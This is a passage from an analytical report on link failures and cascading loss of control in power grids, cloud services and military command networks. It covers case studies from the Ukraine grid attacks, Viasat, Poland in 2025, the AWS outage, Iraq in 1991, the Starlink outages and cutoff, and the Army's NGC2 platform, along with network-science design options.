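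The links between the control rooms and the substations were working when the outage began. The attackers locked the operators out of their workstations, then used the links to send ordinary commands to the breakers. Afterwards they destroyed the links by wiping computers and disabling the devices that pass commands to the substations, so operators who got their workstations back still could not close the breakers remotely. They also tampered with the backup power for some of the companies' equipment and flooded at least one call centre with thousands of calls.

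SANS and E-ISAC conclude that the loss of control caused the outage and that the loss of view only delayed the repair. If the attackers had only cut the links, the breakers would normally have stayed closed and customers would have kept their power.

Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the companies recovered by switching to manual operation, which essentially meant disconnecting the infected computers from the grid. This was probably possible because the attack left the breakers and lines intact. The wrecked equipment connected the control room to the breakers, and someone in the substation can operate a breaker without it. Distributors also typically have branch offices with line crews across their territory, so people were within reach. Because the attack hit only regional distribution, most of the national grid stayed live, whereas the Italian crews in 2003 had to restart a dead one.

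The three companies took far longer to restore remote control than electricity. Two months after the attack, all three were still operating under constraints. CISA's team could not independently check the technical evidence, but SANS and E-ISAC, whose analysts had seen some of it, rated the cyberattack as confirmed.

CISA advises operators to plan for a control system that is working against safe operation, which is harder to handle than one that stops responding. A drone that can fly home without instructions can cope with a lost link but could still obey a convincing false order.

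### Viasat, 2022: turbines that nobody could see

Early on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled tens of thousands of modems that used KA-SAT, a satellite providing broadband across Europe. *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), published by the satellite's owner, Viasat, puts the first malicious traffic at about 03:02 UTC. Modems went offline gradually until about 04:15, when large numbers across Europe went offline within 45 minutes. The attackers had overwritten data that the modems needed to join the network. Viasat found no damage to the satellite or its ground infrastructure. The attack disrupted only one consumer section of the network, so it did not affect the government and mobile customers Viasat served directly on the same satellite.

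The German manufacturer Enercon used some of the modems to monitor and control 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) describes only a loss of remote monitoring and control, although its title suggests that the turbines stopped.

The turbines kept generating. According to Enercon's first statement, which the trade site Evwind reprinted, they ran in automatic mode, in which each turbine regulates itself. Grid operators kept their own access to the turbines and could still reduce their output if the grid required it. Enercon's service staff could no longer detect faults and reset turbines remotely, so a team had to travel to each faulty turbine. Enercon asked owners to report anything unusual.

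A loss of view can therefore slowly turn into a loss of function as faults build up. Suppose one turbine in a hundred stopped each day with a fault that staff usually clear remotely. Crews would have 58 more turbines to visit every day, and any they did not reach would stay idle.

The satellite network was stable again within days, but reconnecting the wind farms took almost eight weeks because teams had to replace hardware at the turbines or fit a mobile connection instead, and many wind farms had no backup link. On 22 March, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were still cut off (Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*). By 19 April, 1,217 were online, with over 95 per cent of the turbines reconnected (Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*).

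Enercon called the damage collateral because neither it nor its customers were the target. Thousands of turbines lost contact on the same morning because their modems shared a network, which makes this a common-cause failure.

### Poland, 2025: thirty farms kept running and a heating plant did not

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a large heat-and-power plant that supplies nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes the effects.

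At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that each site's substation used to exchange data with the regional grid operator. The operators could no longer monitor the sites or control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. Substations of this kind have a main link and a backup link to the operator, but both are useless if the controller that sends data over them fails.

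The farms' survival is limited evidence for their design, because CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid. At two sites the attackers also shut down devices that detect and isolate electrical faults. Generation can continue without these devices, but a short circuit may do more damage.

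A security system at the large plant stopped data-destroying software after it had started on more than 100 computers. The first accounts were therefore reassuring. Paganini's *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (2026) reported that the attackers had affected only communications.

CERT Polska's second investigation, *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that a steam turbine and a water-treatment system stopped at about 07:00 that day at a heat-and-power plant serving about 50,000 residents. The attackers had switched the plant's industrial controllers into a stopped state and locked the staff out with a password.

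The staff restored the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded saved copies of their programs. They began at about 07:30, but the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. The plant briefly lost production, but its customers did not lose heat or electricity.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant, so the company at first blamed the stoppage on a mistake by the contractors' engineers and reported it only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other sites. The investigation took more than three months, partly because resetting the controllers had erased their logs. A unit that loses contact with a command platform might also mistake an attack for a fault, since equipment fails often and the unit cannot see that others are in trouble at the same time.

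The attackers had reached the plant from one of the wind farms, over a private mobile network that the grid operator used to exchange data with its customers. CERT Polska found that any device on the network could contact any other. Neither site needed the other to operate, so a map of dependency links would have shown no path from the wind farm to the heating plant. The percolation models also omit this risk, because in them a connectivity link only helps a network survive.

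CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes the campaign as the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector. As in Ukraine, machines kept running where the attackers destroyed the control link, but production stopped where they sent commands to the machines.

### Amazon Web Services, 2025: a fault that outlived its repair

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing from groups of data centres that it calls regions. On the night of 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its northern Virginia region had an outage that no attacker caused. Heise's *AWS Outage* reported that the outage disabled the messaging service Signal for hours. A command platform that runs in the cloud could depend on similar systems. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains the failure in unusual detail.

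The first fault was in an address record. Computers find an online service by looking up its name in a directory, which returns numerical addresses. DynamoDB is a database that customers and many of AWS's own services use, and its addresses change constantly as AWS adds and removes equipment. One program draws up lists of current addresses. Three copies of a second program, in separate locations, publish the lists independently, so that the loss of one copy does no harm. That night two of the copies interfered with each other:

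1. One copy checked that its list was newer than the published one, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another copy published a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy, relying on its earlier check, replaced the new list with its own old one.
4. The other copy deleted that list because it was so old, which left the record empty.

The first step's check was out of date by the time the program acted on it, and the redundant copies made the conflict possible. The deletion also left every copy unable to publish a new list, so engineers had to step in.

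From 23:48 nobody could open a new connection to the database in that region. Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 02:25. Customers could connect again by 02:40, as their computers discarded the old records. The original fault lasted less than three hours, but AWS puts the end of the event at 14:20, more than 14 hours after it began.

| Time | What failed | Why |
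|---|---|---|
| 23:48–02:40 | connections to the database | the address record was empty |
| 23:48–05:28 | starting new servers | leases expired, then the system renewing them was overloaded |
| 05:28–10:36 | network connections of new servers | a backlog of delayed settings |
| 05:30–14:09 | some load balancers, which share out traffic among servers | health checks removed working equipment |

Customers' servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. AWS's management software keeps a lease on each physical machine, a time-limited registration that it renews by checking the machine every few minutes. These checks needed the database, so leases across the region slowly ran out while it was unreachable. A machine without a lease could keep running its current programs but could not take on new ones, so customers who asked for a new server got an "insufficient capacity" error even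 though the machines were there.

### Why recovery took longer than the fault

When the database came back, the management software tried to renew the leases across the whole region at once. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse.

Suppose, for example, that the software handles 1,000 requests a minute and a request expires after waiting more than five minutes. If 3,000 requests arrive together, the software clears them in three minutes. If 100,000 arrive, it handles 5,000 in time and the rest expire, but it keeps working through the expired ones. The requests sent to replace them join the back of the queue and expire there too. The software stays fully busy but does no useful work, even though the original fault is gone.

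Engineers had no established procedure for this. At 04:14 they began to limit incoming work and restart parts of the management software, which emptied its queues. By 05:28 every lease had been restored.

The repair then overloaded the system that sends network settings to new servers, because hours of delayed changes were waiting. New servers started but could not communicate until their settings arrived. Health checks, the automatic tests that take faulty equipment out of service, began testing some of these servers too early, so sound equipment alternately failed and passed. The extra work slowed the checking system, which triggered automatic switching that removed still more capacity.

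At 09:36 engineers turned off this automatic switching, and the working equipment returned to service. AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. The Spanish power plants that disconnected to protect themselves similarly removed capacity from their grid.

Engineers also slowed the recovery deliberately. They limited new requests until the systems had stabilised, began to relax the limits at 11:23, and had normal service for new servers at 13:50. Some customers of Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large datasets, waited longer. Automatic software had tried to replace Redshift machines whose credentials had expired, but no replacements could start. Staff restored the last of the affected clusters at 04:05 on 21 October, 28 hours after the first fault.

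The backup for AWS's own customer support failed in a different way. Support moved to another region as planned, and the system was designed to ignore an account-checking component if that component failed. But the component returned wrong answers instead, and the support site locked out legitimate users. Fan and colleagues' detection model had the same weakness. It could handle a missing camera, but not one whose images arrived late.

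AWS's system, like the superconducting films, did not recover as soon as the original cause was gone. A command platform would face a similar danger when jamming stops. Hundreds of units would reconnect at once, each requesting updates and sending hours of stored reports, many of them stale. If the platform processed these reports in order of arrival, it could spend its first hour on old positions before reaching current ones. An opponent could exploit this by jamming in short bursts, so that units reconnected again before the platform had recovered from the previous burst.

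### When a lost link stops the work

Machines in these cases generally kept doing what they were already doing, as long as they had the instructions and energy they needed on site. A turbine has its own controller and wind, and a running server has its program in memory. But operators and customers could not make changes that depended on the control links. Enercon could not reset a turbine that had tripped, Polish operators could not adjust a farm from their control room, and AWS's customers could not start a new server.

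A lost link stops a function when the machine must receive something over it before acting, such as fresh data, a renewed permission or a command. How soon the function stops depends on how long the last one received stays valid. AWS's leases lapsed over two and a half hours, so engineers had some time, and repairing the record before many leases ran out would have prevented the later collapse. Day-long leases would probably have prevented it too, but the software would have kept out-of-date information about its machines for longer.

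An attacker who controls the link can stop a function at once, whatever the machine has stored. The breakers in Ukraine and the turbine at the smaller Polish plant were working until they received an order to stop. People got both running again within hours because the machines were undamaged, staff could reach them, and they could be operated another way, by hand in Ukraine and from saved programs in Poland. None of these conditions holds for an unmanned machine over enemy territory, and its owner could not send a technician as Enercon did.

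Command also depends on responding to change much more than power generation does. A wind farm can do its job by carrying on as before, but a force that does so may fire at places the enemy has left. An artillery battery that receives all its targets from the platform still has working guns after it loses the link, but it has no current targets, so for its commander, losing the link is equivalent to losing the guns.

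Some systems are designed to lose a function when the link is cut. If a strike needs a commander's approval and the approval travels over the link, cutting the link prevents the strike, as the rule intends. An armed drone that kept attacking after losing contact would be more robust in the sense used in network science, but nobody could call it back. Designers have to decide separately for each function, such as navigation, self-defence or attack, whether it should continue without contact.

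## Command networks that lost links in war and in exercises

In 1991, some of Iraq's air defence weapons needed instructions from a command centre, while others could fire without any. When the United States and its allies attacked the centres, the weapons that depended on them fared much worse. More recently, both armies in Ukraine have lost access to Starlink, a satellite internet service they used for much of their command. Each loss showed which jobs depended on the link, though none of these networks was a fused AI platform.

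### Iraq, 1991: an air defence run from the centre

The main source on Iraq's air defence network is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), whose analysts had few Iraqi records. Iraq had divided its airspace into four sectors. Radar stations and observers reported to local intercept centres, which passed the reports to a sector centre, and a national centre in Baghdad made the most important decisions. Orders then went down to airfields and missile batteries. KARI, a computer system from a French company, connected the parts.

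The links had plenty of redundancy. Spare land lines joined the sector centres to Baghdad, the centres could switch between cable and microwave radio, and hardened shelters protected the equipment. But each sector had only one centre to run it.

KARI also had weaknesses unrelated to centralisation. It was built to meet raids by Israel or Iran, so its coverage towards Saudi Arabia was thin, and it could handle only as many aircraft as another Middle Eastern air force might send. From 17 January 1991 the allies flew an average of about 1,600 combat sorties a day. They struck KARI, hunted missile batteries and patrolled over Iraqi airfields, and had air superiority by the end of the first day. Over the whole war they lost 38 aircraft to enemy action, about one for every 1,800 combat sorties, compared with one for every 383 that the United States flew over North Vietnam in 1967.

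The sector centre at Kirkuk, in the north, was out of action for only a few days, but the northern defences shot down none of the American aircraft that attacked from Turkey. The survey's analysts think attacks on the region's air defences were part of the reason. A map of working nodes would have shown the northern centre as intact for most of the war, even though the defences it ran achieved almost nothing.

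### What Iraq's weapons could do on their own

| Part of the defence | What it needed from the centres | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | directions from controllers on the ground | fewer than five flights on the ninth day |
| Radar-guided missiles | warning and assigned targets | the allies largely suppressed them |
| Guns and heat-seeking missiles | little or nothing | still dangerous at low altitude in heavily defended areas |
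| Mobile ballistic missiles | probably launch orders | the allies hunted them until the end of the war |

Iraq had about 8,000 anti-aircraft guns. From Balloons to Drones' *Looking Back at Iraqi Air Defences during Operation DESERT STORM* says the guns were reportedly designed to operate independently of the wider system. Their crews fired barrages in preset directions, which requires no outside data.

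That crude method could not stop the bombing, but it made the bombing less effective without any help from Baghdad. After losing several aircraft in the first three days, allied commanders ordered all bombers to stay at medium altitude, above the guns' reach of about 15,000 feet. Unguided bombs were less accurate from there, crews could not see what they had hit, and clouds more often hid the target. The winter was also unusually cloudy, and by 6 February the US Air Force estimated that weather had diverted or cancelled about half of the attack sorties into Iraq.

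Fighters depended most on the centres. Iraqi pilots were used to taking directions from the ground and rarely adapted when the situation changed in combat. But the loss of their controllers may not be why they stopped flying. Iraq had also kept its aircraft out of danger during its war with Iran, and between 20 and 30 of its support aircraft left for Iranian airfields before the bombing began. More than 100 combat aircraft followed once it was under way. The U.S. Air Force survey attributes the end of Iraqi flying as much to this policy of avoiding danger as to allied success in air combat. When a force stops operating after losing its links, an observer cannot assume that the lost links are the cause.

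The allies had better-trained pilots, aircraft that radar could barely detect, and far greater numbers. They also attacked everything at once, so the war cannot show what would have happened if they had only cut KARI's links.

### Starlink, July 2025: one fault along the whole front

Starlink, which the American company SpaceX runs, connects small dishes on the ground to satellites in low orbit. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 of these dishes by April 2025, and its army uses them to send live video from drones to command posts and artillery crews.

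At 22:41 on 24 July 2025, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that Starlink was down along the entire front. *Starlink back online overnight* (Protz, 2025) reports that service returned between about 00:35 and 01:05. The outage was worldwide, and the company traced it to internal software that runs its core network. The terminals and satellites were undamaged, but they all depended on that software. This was a common-cause failure, so a unit with a second Starlink dish in reserve would have lost both.

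In *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025), a Reuters report published by Arab News, Brovdi said that combat missions went ahead without a video feed and that crews used strike drones for reconnaissance. Without the feed, people elsewhere could not see what the crews saw. Another drone commander said that his unit had to postpone several operations.

Brovdi wanted the Ukrainian army to diversify its communications. Oleksandr Dmitriev, who founded OCHI, a system that collects video from thousands of drone crews, wanted local systems that can work without the internet. He called commanding units through cloud services a "huge risk" and said that without the internet the ability to fight is "practically gone".

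A second provider would have kept the feeds running that night, but it would not help a unit whose long-distance links are all jammed. A local system would still work there, though its users would see only their own part of the front. Dmitriev's warning seems too strong for an outage of this length, since Brovdi's crews kept flying missions, but it might hold for an outage that lasted days.

Nobody has published a count of the missions that units flew or cancelled during the outage, which came at night. The fault was worldwide, so it probably also cut off Russian troops, who Ukrainian officials said at the time were using Starlink widely. The outage therefore showed how far Ukraine depended on one service, but not what happens when one side loses a service and the other keeps it.

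### Starlink, February 2026: one side is cut off

That second situation arose the following winter, with Russia on the losing side. SpaceX does not sell Starlink in Russia, but Russian forces had been buying terminals abroad through front people, and by late 2025 they were also mounting them on drones. One of these was the Molniya, a cheap plywood and foam drone with an average range of about 30 kilometres. With a Starlink terminal, its operators could steer it in real time from up to 100 kilometres away, and Ukrainian jammers had much less effect on it, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026).

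Ukraine and SpaceX cut Russian forces off from Starlink in steps. By 31 January they had blocked any terminal moving faster than about 90 kilometres an hour, which affects drones but not stationary dishes. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister announced a list of approved terminals and said all others would lose service. The Polish research institute OSW, in *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, dates the cutoff to 5 February, while the Institute for the Study of War dates it to 1 February. The Ukrainian army registered most of its own terminals in time, and an adviser to the defence minister said the change caused it no serious problems.

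### How large was the effect?

Daily counts of combat engagements do not show that losing Starlink reduced the number of Russian assaults. The Insider's *No connection* (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 engagements on 1 February and never more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February, a drop of at least 40 per cent. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusual. If OSW's date is right, the drop also came three days before most terminals stopped working. Later in the month, Estonian military intelligence put the average at around 200 a day and described it as stable.

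Territorial changes are also weak evidence of the block's effect. Ukrainian troops counter-attacked in the south and retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week by one calculation, or 49 by a more conservative estimate. NATO officials linked the success directly to the block. But Ukraine had moved large forces into the area beforehand, and some Ukrainian sources said Russia had never held some of the towns reportedly retaken. Meanwhile, Russian troops advanced towards Sloviansk and in Kostiantynivka, according to OSW. The block applied along the whole front, so if it had paralysed Russian command, Russian attacks should have stalled there too. It may have created an opening that Ukraine could use only where it had enough troops.

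The case for an effect on drones is much stronger, because a drone steered over Starlink cannot do its job without it. At the start of February, Rubikon, Russia's leading drone unit, stopped posting videos of strikes far behind the front. Ukrainian soldiers reported that Molniya drones had vanished from one region where they used to hit supply routes. The missing videos don't prove that the strikes stopped, but they are consistent with the soldiers' reports. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIV*, Welsch reports a Ukrainian commander's estimate that Russian drone attacks closer to the front had become 20 to 40 per cent less effective. That is one officer's estimate, and the Ukrainian side wanted the block to work. The Institute for the Study of War expected the block to weaken long-range strikes on supply routes but not to stop the campaign nearer the front, where Russian crews had other ways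 to control their drones.

Most of Russia's large attack drones fly to a target that the crew sets before launch, so they need no link in flight. Welsch counted 181 long-range drones a night in February, up from 143 in January. Other things also changed between the two months, but the rise fits the idea that the block did more harm to weapons that relied more on a connection.

### Did Russian command break down?

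Russian war bloggers described chaos after Russian forces lost Starlink. One wrote that control over the front had returned to its 2022 level, and another that most command posts had no video and could reach their soldiers only over radios that the Ukrainians listened to. Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said the loss had not affected the drone forces. A senior communications officer said that only some units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy. Those denials are hard to reconcile with the effort Russian soldiers then made to get their terminals back.

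In RBC-Ukraine's *How Starlink and Telegram outages hit Russian army* (2026), Colonel Ants Kiviselg, head of Estonia's military intelligence centre, says that the Russian chain of command had not collapsed but that the restrictions had certainly affected it, disrupting fire control and slowing coordination between units.

Kiviselg attributed only part of this to Starlink. At about the same time, the Russian authorities were restricting Telegram, a messaging service that Russian units used to talk to one another. In Kiviselg's account, the loss of Starlink reduced drone attacks on Ukrainian rear units, while the limits on Telegram slowed the flow of information between neighbouring units. The two effects are hard to separate because some units had been using Starlink to reach Telegram.

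A Ukrainian military expert told The Insider that almost every Russian trench had once been connected to a single pool of information. After the block, only the upper levels of command would have full internet access, and everyone else would have to rely on voice messages. Units could still receive orders, but they could no longer see footage from a neighbouring unit's drone. This is a serious loss for an army that sends small groups of soldiers between enemy positions, because someone has to guide each group and direct fire around it.

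### Substitutes that gave units away

For several days Russian units relied mostly on older equipment. By 9 February, according to OSW, large deliveries of terminals for Russia's own communications satellites had begun, and drone crews were making more use of mesh networks. Each substitute had a drawback:

| Substitute | What it restored | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian radios | voice | need relays beyond 10 to 15 km |
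| Field telephones and cable | voice, and data over fibre | slow to lay and hide |
| Wi-Fi bridges between antennas | data between fixed points | Ukrainian drones attack the antennas |
| Russian Yamal satellites | little more than text messages, by one account | large dish, and wind or snow breaks the connection |
| Starlink terminals registered to Ukrainians | full service | registration can reveal the user's position |

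Russians paid Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names and, according to a Ukrainian government body, pressed the families of prisoners of war to do the same. Ukrainian hackers exploited this by setting up false registration services on Telegram and collected details from about 2,400 Russian users, including the positions of many units. Welsch reports that these users' access was then blocked. The big satellite dishes also gave away positions, because a dish often shows where a company or battalion has its command post.

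This is a small cascade of a kind that the network models leave out. Losing a link destroyed nothing by itself, but it led soldiers to use equipment that exposed them, which endangered command posts that had been safe while the link worked. The damage depended on people's choices, so a diagram of dependency links would not have shown it. A test that cuts a platform's links and measures only the first hour would also miss it.

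Estimates of the recovery time vary because they refer to different kinds of recovery. Russian units regained some form of contact within days. By Ukrainian estimates, Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command. The commander whom Welsch cites expected substitutes to be in place within one or two months, but thought Russia would need three to five years to match the performance it had lost.

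Reuters reported in 2025 that SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, had ordered the company to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in 2022. An army can therefore lose such a link because the supplier ends the service, without any jamming or software fault. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the models in Maven raised the same problem.

### The warning about the US Army's new platform

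Public evidence on current American platforms comes from reviews and exercises. The most critical document is an internal memo of 5 September 2025 on NGC2, the Army's new command platform. In it, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that the Army should treat it as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting access undetected.

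BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, another Reuters report, lists the system's faults. Any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their security clearance, and the system did not log what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

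None of these faults would make a link fail, but they affect how far the damage would spread once an intruder was inside. The attackers in Poland reached a heating plant from a wind farm because any device on their shared network could contact any other. A platform on which every user can open everything also lacks internal barriers. Without a log, staff who discovered an intruder could not tell which reports the intruder had seen or misused. They might have to distrust all the information on the platform or shut it down as a precaution, which would help the enemy.

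The companies and the Army played the memo down. Anduril, which leads the prototype, called it an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development. Palantir said the review had found no vulnerabilities in its own platform, which does not address the criticism of other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the review was part of a process for finding and fixing such problems.

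Their argument is reasonable for an early prototype, and a review is meant to find flaws before soldiers depend on a system. The memo is therefore poor evidence about NGC2 today. Axios reports that Army Cyber Command has since assessed the platform's defences alongside its trials, and that security teams scan each application before and during use, but it gives no results from the assessments.

### The desert exercise of July 2026

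The largest public trial took place in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, a training area of about 1,000 square miles in the Mojave Desert. The 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 in a mock battle against a dedicated opposing force. Axios reported three events relevant to link failure, none of which brought the platform down.

Some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of the platform because of connectivity problems. Neither Axios nor the U.S. Army says how many soldiers lost access, for how long, what they could no longer do, or whether the opposing force caused the problems. The Army says the platform can use private 5G, satellite and ground links, so a unit should have more than one route. Whether those routes share software, as all Starlink terminals do, would matter as much as how many there are.

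Some soldiers also kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use the tablets, not because they were planning for lost links. The maps would still have helped in an outage. As soldiers grow confident with the tablets, they may stop keeping the maps, and units would then lose their backup just as they came to depend on the platform.

In the third case, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated whether someone had compromised it. Such a barrier can stop a fault from spreading, and the 2025 memo had described a platform with few of them. But a false alarm removes a working application. The Spanish power plants that disconnected in 2025 also did so as a protective measure. The effect of a quarantine depends on how many other applications need the quarantined one, and NGC2 has more than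 40 applications on a shared data layer. Axios does not report which application it was or whether the investigators found anything wrong.

The way soldiers log in could also matter when links fail. Soldiers using an earlier version of the tablet software had to type long passwords repeatedly, with gloves on, inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the companies replace this with a single log-in and further security checks in the background. If those checks need the network, a soldier who loses contact could also lose access to the map stored on the tablet, much as Amazon's machines lost their leases. The public accounts do not describe how NGC2 handles this.

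Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the platform "functional but not optimized". The Army still declared it ready to spread to other formations, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the greatest danger was moving too slowly. An exercise can show that a platform works, with some faults, for a division on a desert range. It is much weaker evidence of how the platform would perform if an enemy attacked its links for weeks and learned from each attempt.

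### What government auditors found in 2025

The Pentagon's wider plan to connect the sensors of all the services lacked a framework to guide spending and measure progress, GAO reported in April 2025. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the plan. The department had held 12 experiments in sharing data but had not spread the lessons widely, so units risked solving problems others had already solved. The auditors recommended a framework, a way to share lessons, and a plan to deal with the main obstacles. The Pentagon agreed with the last two and partly with the first, saying that an existing process for managing investments could serve much of that purpose.

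The audit was about management and did not test how any system behaves when links fail, but two of its findings bear on that question. Officials told the auditors that the department would have no single store of data and no single layer joining it all. Separate stores slow sharing, which is why GAO treats fragmentation as a problem, but they also prevent one fault from reaching everything. The separation exists largely because each service buys its own equipment, not because anyone designed it to contain failures, and shared suppliers can undo it. Officials at several organisations worried that the Pentagon could become locked into one company's AI software. If it did, systems that look separate would have a common point of failure.

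During one operation, the targeting team of the 18th Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day, or about one every 26 minutes. Its officials believed that better AI tools could raise this to 5,000 a day, or one every 17 seconds. Staff work on many targets in parallel, so they can spend longer than this on each one. But if a feed froze for an hour without anyone noticing, the team would process about two targets using old data at the first rate and more than 200 at the second.

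### A disputed case of stale data

Old data can reach a commander even when no link is attacked. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven software the US military used in the campaign, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). If the press reports are right, a record that nobody had updated or checked was enough to cause the error without any jamming. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

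## Design choices that limit cascades

A force can lose links and keep fighting if its units, data and repairs do not all depend on the same network. Designers can arrange this in several ways, but each has drawbacks, and for most of them theory, experiments and experience only partly agree.

### Units that can work alone

In network science, an autonomous node is a unit that can work without the platform. With enough autonomous nodes, the coupling falls below its critical value and collapse becomes gradual instead of sudden. In random networks with four links per node, about 40 per cent of the nodes must be autonomous if they are chosen at random. Schneider, Yazdani and colleagues (2011), in *Towards designing robust coupled networks*, found that about 10 per cent is enough if the designer picks the right ones.

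Researchers removed nodes at random from one of two networks in which 90 per cent of the nodes depended on a partner in the other network. When the autonomous 10 per cent were chosen at random, the pair collapsed suddenly after about 45 per cent of the attacked network had been removed. When the best-connected nodes in both networks were autonomous, the pair declined smoothly and lasted until about 65 per cent had been removed. A single network lasts until 75 per cent of its nodes have been removed.

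A designer who can only remove dependencies between existing pairs of partners does better to choose pairs by how well connected they are in the network that is not under attack. Hubs in that network fail mainly because their partners fail, so making them independent helped a great deal. Doing the same for hubs in the attacked network hardly helped, because random damage hits them whether or not they depend on anything. If an enemy is attacking a platform's field units, the best-connected servers should therefore get their own power and communications first.

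The number of links a node has can be a poor guide to which nodes to choose when a network consists of clusters. Schneider and colleagues also tested networks of four clusters with only a few links between them. In these networks, choosing the nodes that lay on the largest number of shortest routes worked better than choosing those with the most links. Such nodes join the clusters and may have few links of their own, like a relay between two brigades.

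In a model of 39 communications servers and 310 power nodes in Italy, making four servers autonomous significantly improved the network's chances of surviving the random loss of 14 servers. In the model, failures can pass both ways between servers and power nodes, which investigators of Italy's 2003 blackout did not find. The result illustrates the method on a real layout, but it does not show that four autonomous servers would have prevented the blackout.

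Autonomy is expensive because each unit needs its own sensors, power, maps and software, as well as training to decide alone. It also needs the authority to do so. An autonomous unit decides with less information than the platform would have supplied, and its commander may be unable to call it back.

Researchers disagree about which nodes to protect. Singh, Chandrasekar and Senthilkumar (2024), in *Streamlined approach to mitigation of cascading failure in complex networks*, found that protecting nodes with a moderate number of links works better than protecting hubs. In their model, a node fails when the share of its neighbours still working drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.86, a node with seven links fails after losing one neighbour, because six sevenths is 0.857, but a node with eight links survives. Hubs therefore rarely fail early, while nodes with one or two links fail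 easily but affect few others. Nodes in between can fail early and have enough links to spread the failure.

The right choice depends on how units fail. A gun crew that stops when its only server stops fits the model of Schneider and colleagues. A map that becomes useless when too many feeds are missing is closer to the model of Singh and colleagues. Experience in war supports autonomy but also shows its limits. In 1991, Iraq's guns kept firing without their control centres and made the bombing less accurate, but they did not stop it.

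### Splitting the network on purpose

During a cascade, grid operators can open selected lines to split the grid into islands that run independently. They can reconnect the islands once the failure is cleared (*Controlled Islanding via Weak Submodularity*, 2018). According to *A Spectral Representation of Power Systems with Applications to Adaptive Grid Partitioning* (2021), an island's supply and demand should be almost equal, so that few customers lose power, and its lines must be able to carry the resulting flows.

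Separation protects an area only if the area has what it needs, which Italy did not when it became an unplanned island in 2003.

In a command network, the equivalent of balanced power is a working mix of sensors, commanders and weapons. Suppose a force has two scouts, two command posts and two gun batteries. If a split gives each half one of each, both halves can still find and strike targets. If one half gets both scouts and the other gets both batteries, neither half can do both, even though every unit is intact.

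Choosing when to split a grid into islands is difficult, because splitting too early gives up help from neighbours and splitting too late may not stop the cascade. Operators often use islanding as a last resort, when generators are falling out of step with one another, according to *A New Index based on Power Splitting Indices for Predicting Proper Time* (2023), which proposes a way to predict when a grid is about to split by itself. In *Proactive Islanding of the Power Grid to Mitigate High-Impact Low-Frequency Events*, Biswas, Bernabeu and Picarelli (2019) suggest splitting a grid before an expected threat whose nature is unclear. In their tests on a detailed model of PJM's grid in the eastern United States, the best boundaries changed with power flows, which varied by season. A command network would have to redraw its boundaries far more often, because its units move.

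A milder option is to keep only single lines between regions. The current from a failed line then cannot loop through a neighbouring region and overload lines there. A platform could similarly let regions exchange data only through a gateway that checks it. The gateway would have hindered the attackers who reached a Polish heating plant from a wind farm, but it would also be a target and a bottleneck.

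Operators can also give up part of a network to save the rest. Valdez and colleagues describe a strategy for overload cascades that removes some of the least-loaded nodes just after the first failure. Beyond an optimal share, further removals do more damage than they prevent. On a platform, this might mean switching off routine video so that urgent reports get through.

The evidence for planned splitting comes mostly from simulated grids. Korkali and colleagues' simulations suggest that splitting has a drawback, because the links it cuts could spread a failure but also carry the measurements and commands that stop one. Automatic splitting adds another risk, because an enemy who could imitate its trigger could make a force divide itself.

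### Different carriers and different suppliers

A unit with several sources of support can keep working as long as one survives, a rule that *Optimal Allocation of Interconnecting Links in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) describes for nodes in coupled networks. How much a spare link helps depends on whether it fails independently of the original link.

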